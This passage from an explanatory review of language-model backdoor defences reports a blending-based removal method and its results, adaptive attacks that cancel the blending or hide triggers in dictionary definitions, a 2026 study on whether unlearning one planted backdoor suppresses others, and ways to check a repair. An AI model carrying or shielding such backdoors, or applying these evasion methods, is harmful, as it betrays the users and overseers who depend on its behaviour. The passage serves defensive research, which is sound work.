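The table gives a selection of the results, including the worst loss of ordinary ability.

| Model and task | Attack success before | After | Ordinary score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, recognising emotions | 100% | 3.1% | 91.3% | 93.0% |
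| GPT2-XL, recognising emotions | 74.9% | 3.6% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Llama-2, writing code | 29% | 4% | 12.8% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, chat, triggers spread over several turns | 75% | 16% | 74% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1, chat, a single trigger | 5% | 0% | 93% | 79% |

The first two rows involve a backdoor that needs several triggers at once. Ordinary fine-tuning left its success rate on Llama-2 at 100% and took 227 minutes, compared with 34 for the new method. Blending accounted for most of the new method's effect. The definitions helped less, partly because the program sometimes selected empty words such as "really", or defined "get" as a shot in tennis. The chat tests used only 100 examples, so small differences there may be due to chance.

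Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence. One prepared the suspect model to cancel out the blending and succeeded 15.3% of the time according to the paper's results table, but 8.6% according to its text. Another hid the trigger in the dictionary definitions and succeeded 13.5% of the time. When the customer had no clean data and used examples written by GPT-5 instead, the attack succeeded 6.7% of the time and accuracy fell by about five points.

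The customer doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need an original model without the backdoor. If the attacker poisoned the pretraining data, the original may contain the backdoor too, and blending would then bring it back. The experiments covered only backdoors, so they don't show that blending would correct a false fact.

### Removing one backdoor to weaken others

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) asked whether removing a known backdoor also removes unknown ones. They used eight backdoors and six models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters. Two backdoors made the model switch to French or German, two made its text positive or negative, two put its text in capitals or lower case, and two made the model produce a fixed sentence. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words.

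To remove one backdoor, researchers trained the model for 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens, on ordinary text. They inserted the backdoor's trigger into 1% of the examples and kept the normal text after it, so the model learned to ignore the trigger.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the French backdoor initially worked almost every time. Removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor suppressed it, but removing one of the fixed-sentence backdoors barely changed it. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly kept working after others were removed. Training on clean text alone didn't suppress backdoors this way, so the suppression wasn't just forgetting. Compared with clean training, the removals lowered this model's scores on three general tests by at most 0.7 points.

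Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant their own backdoors and then remove them, hoping to remove an attacker's too. This is promising, but the similarity of the triggers may explain part of the result, since a model could learn to ignore any group of three strange words. When the team replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one. However, they had chosen a pair that already showed weak transfer, so this test is inconclusive.

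They also found that removing one backdoor suppressed another when both removals changed the model's internal activity in similar ways. A defender can't measure this similarity for an unknown backdoor, because doing so requires the backdoor's trigger and a successful removal for comparison. An attacker might also design a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes.

### Checking the repair

A good overall score is weak evidence that a repair worked. If a model predicts travel times for 1,000 roads and is still 5 minutes wrong on one of them, that error adds only 0.005 minutes to its average error. The defender should compare the model's prediction for the affected road with a trusted reference, such as times recorded by a test car. The repair should not have used those reference records, because a method that stops when it scores well on certain records will score well on them whether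 or not the repair worked.

The standard privacy check can also mislead. It tests whether a model's error on a deleted record is suspiciously low, which would suggest that the record still influences the model. Most of the methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested did well on this check. The researchers also used a more sensitive check, which adds harmless random noise to some training records and later measures how strongly the model responds to that particular noise. In one case the measure fell from 0.35 before unlearning to 0.23 afterwards, but complete removal would have brought it to about zero.

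A developer can use the same idea to test a repair before relying on it. They poison a copy of the data, train a small model on it, run the repair and compare the result with a model retrained without the false records.

A defender who knows the trigger needs to test it many times. A backdoor that still works 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of going undetected in ten independent tests, and it takes 59 tests to bring that chance below 5%. The defender should repeat the tests after any later unlearning, since removing other data can strengthen a backdoor. If nobody knows the trigger, it is safer to return to a version of the model from before the first false record.
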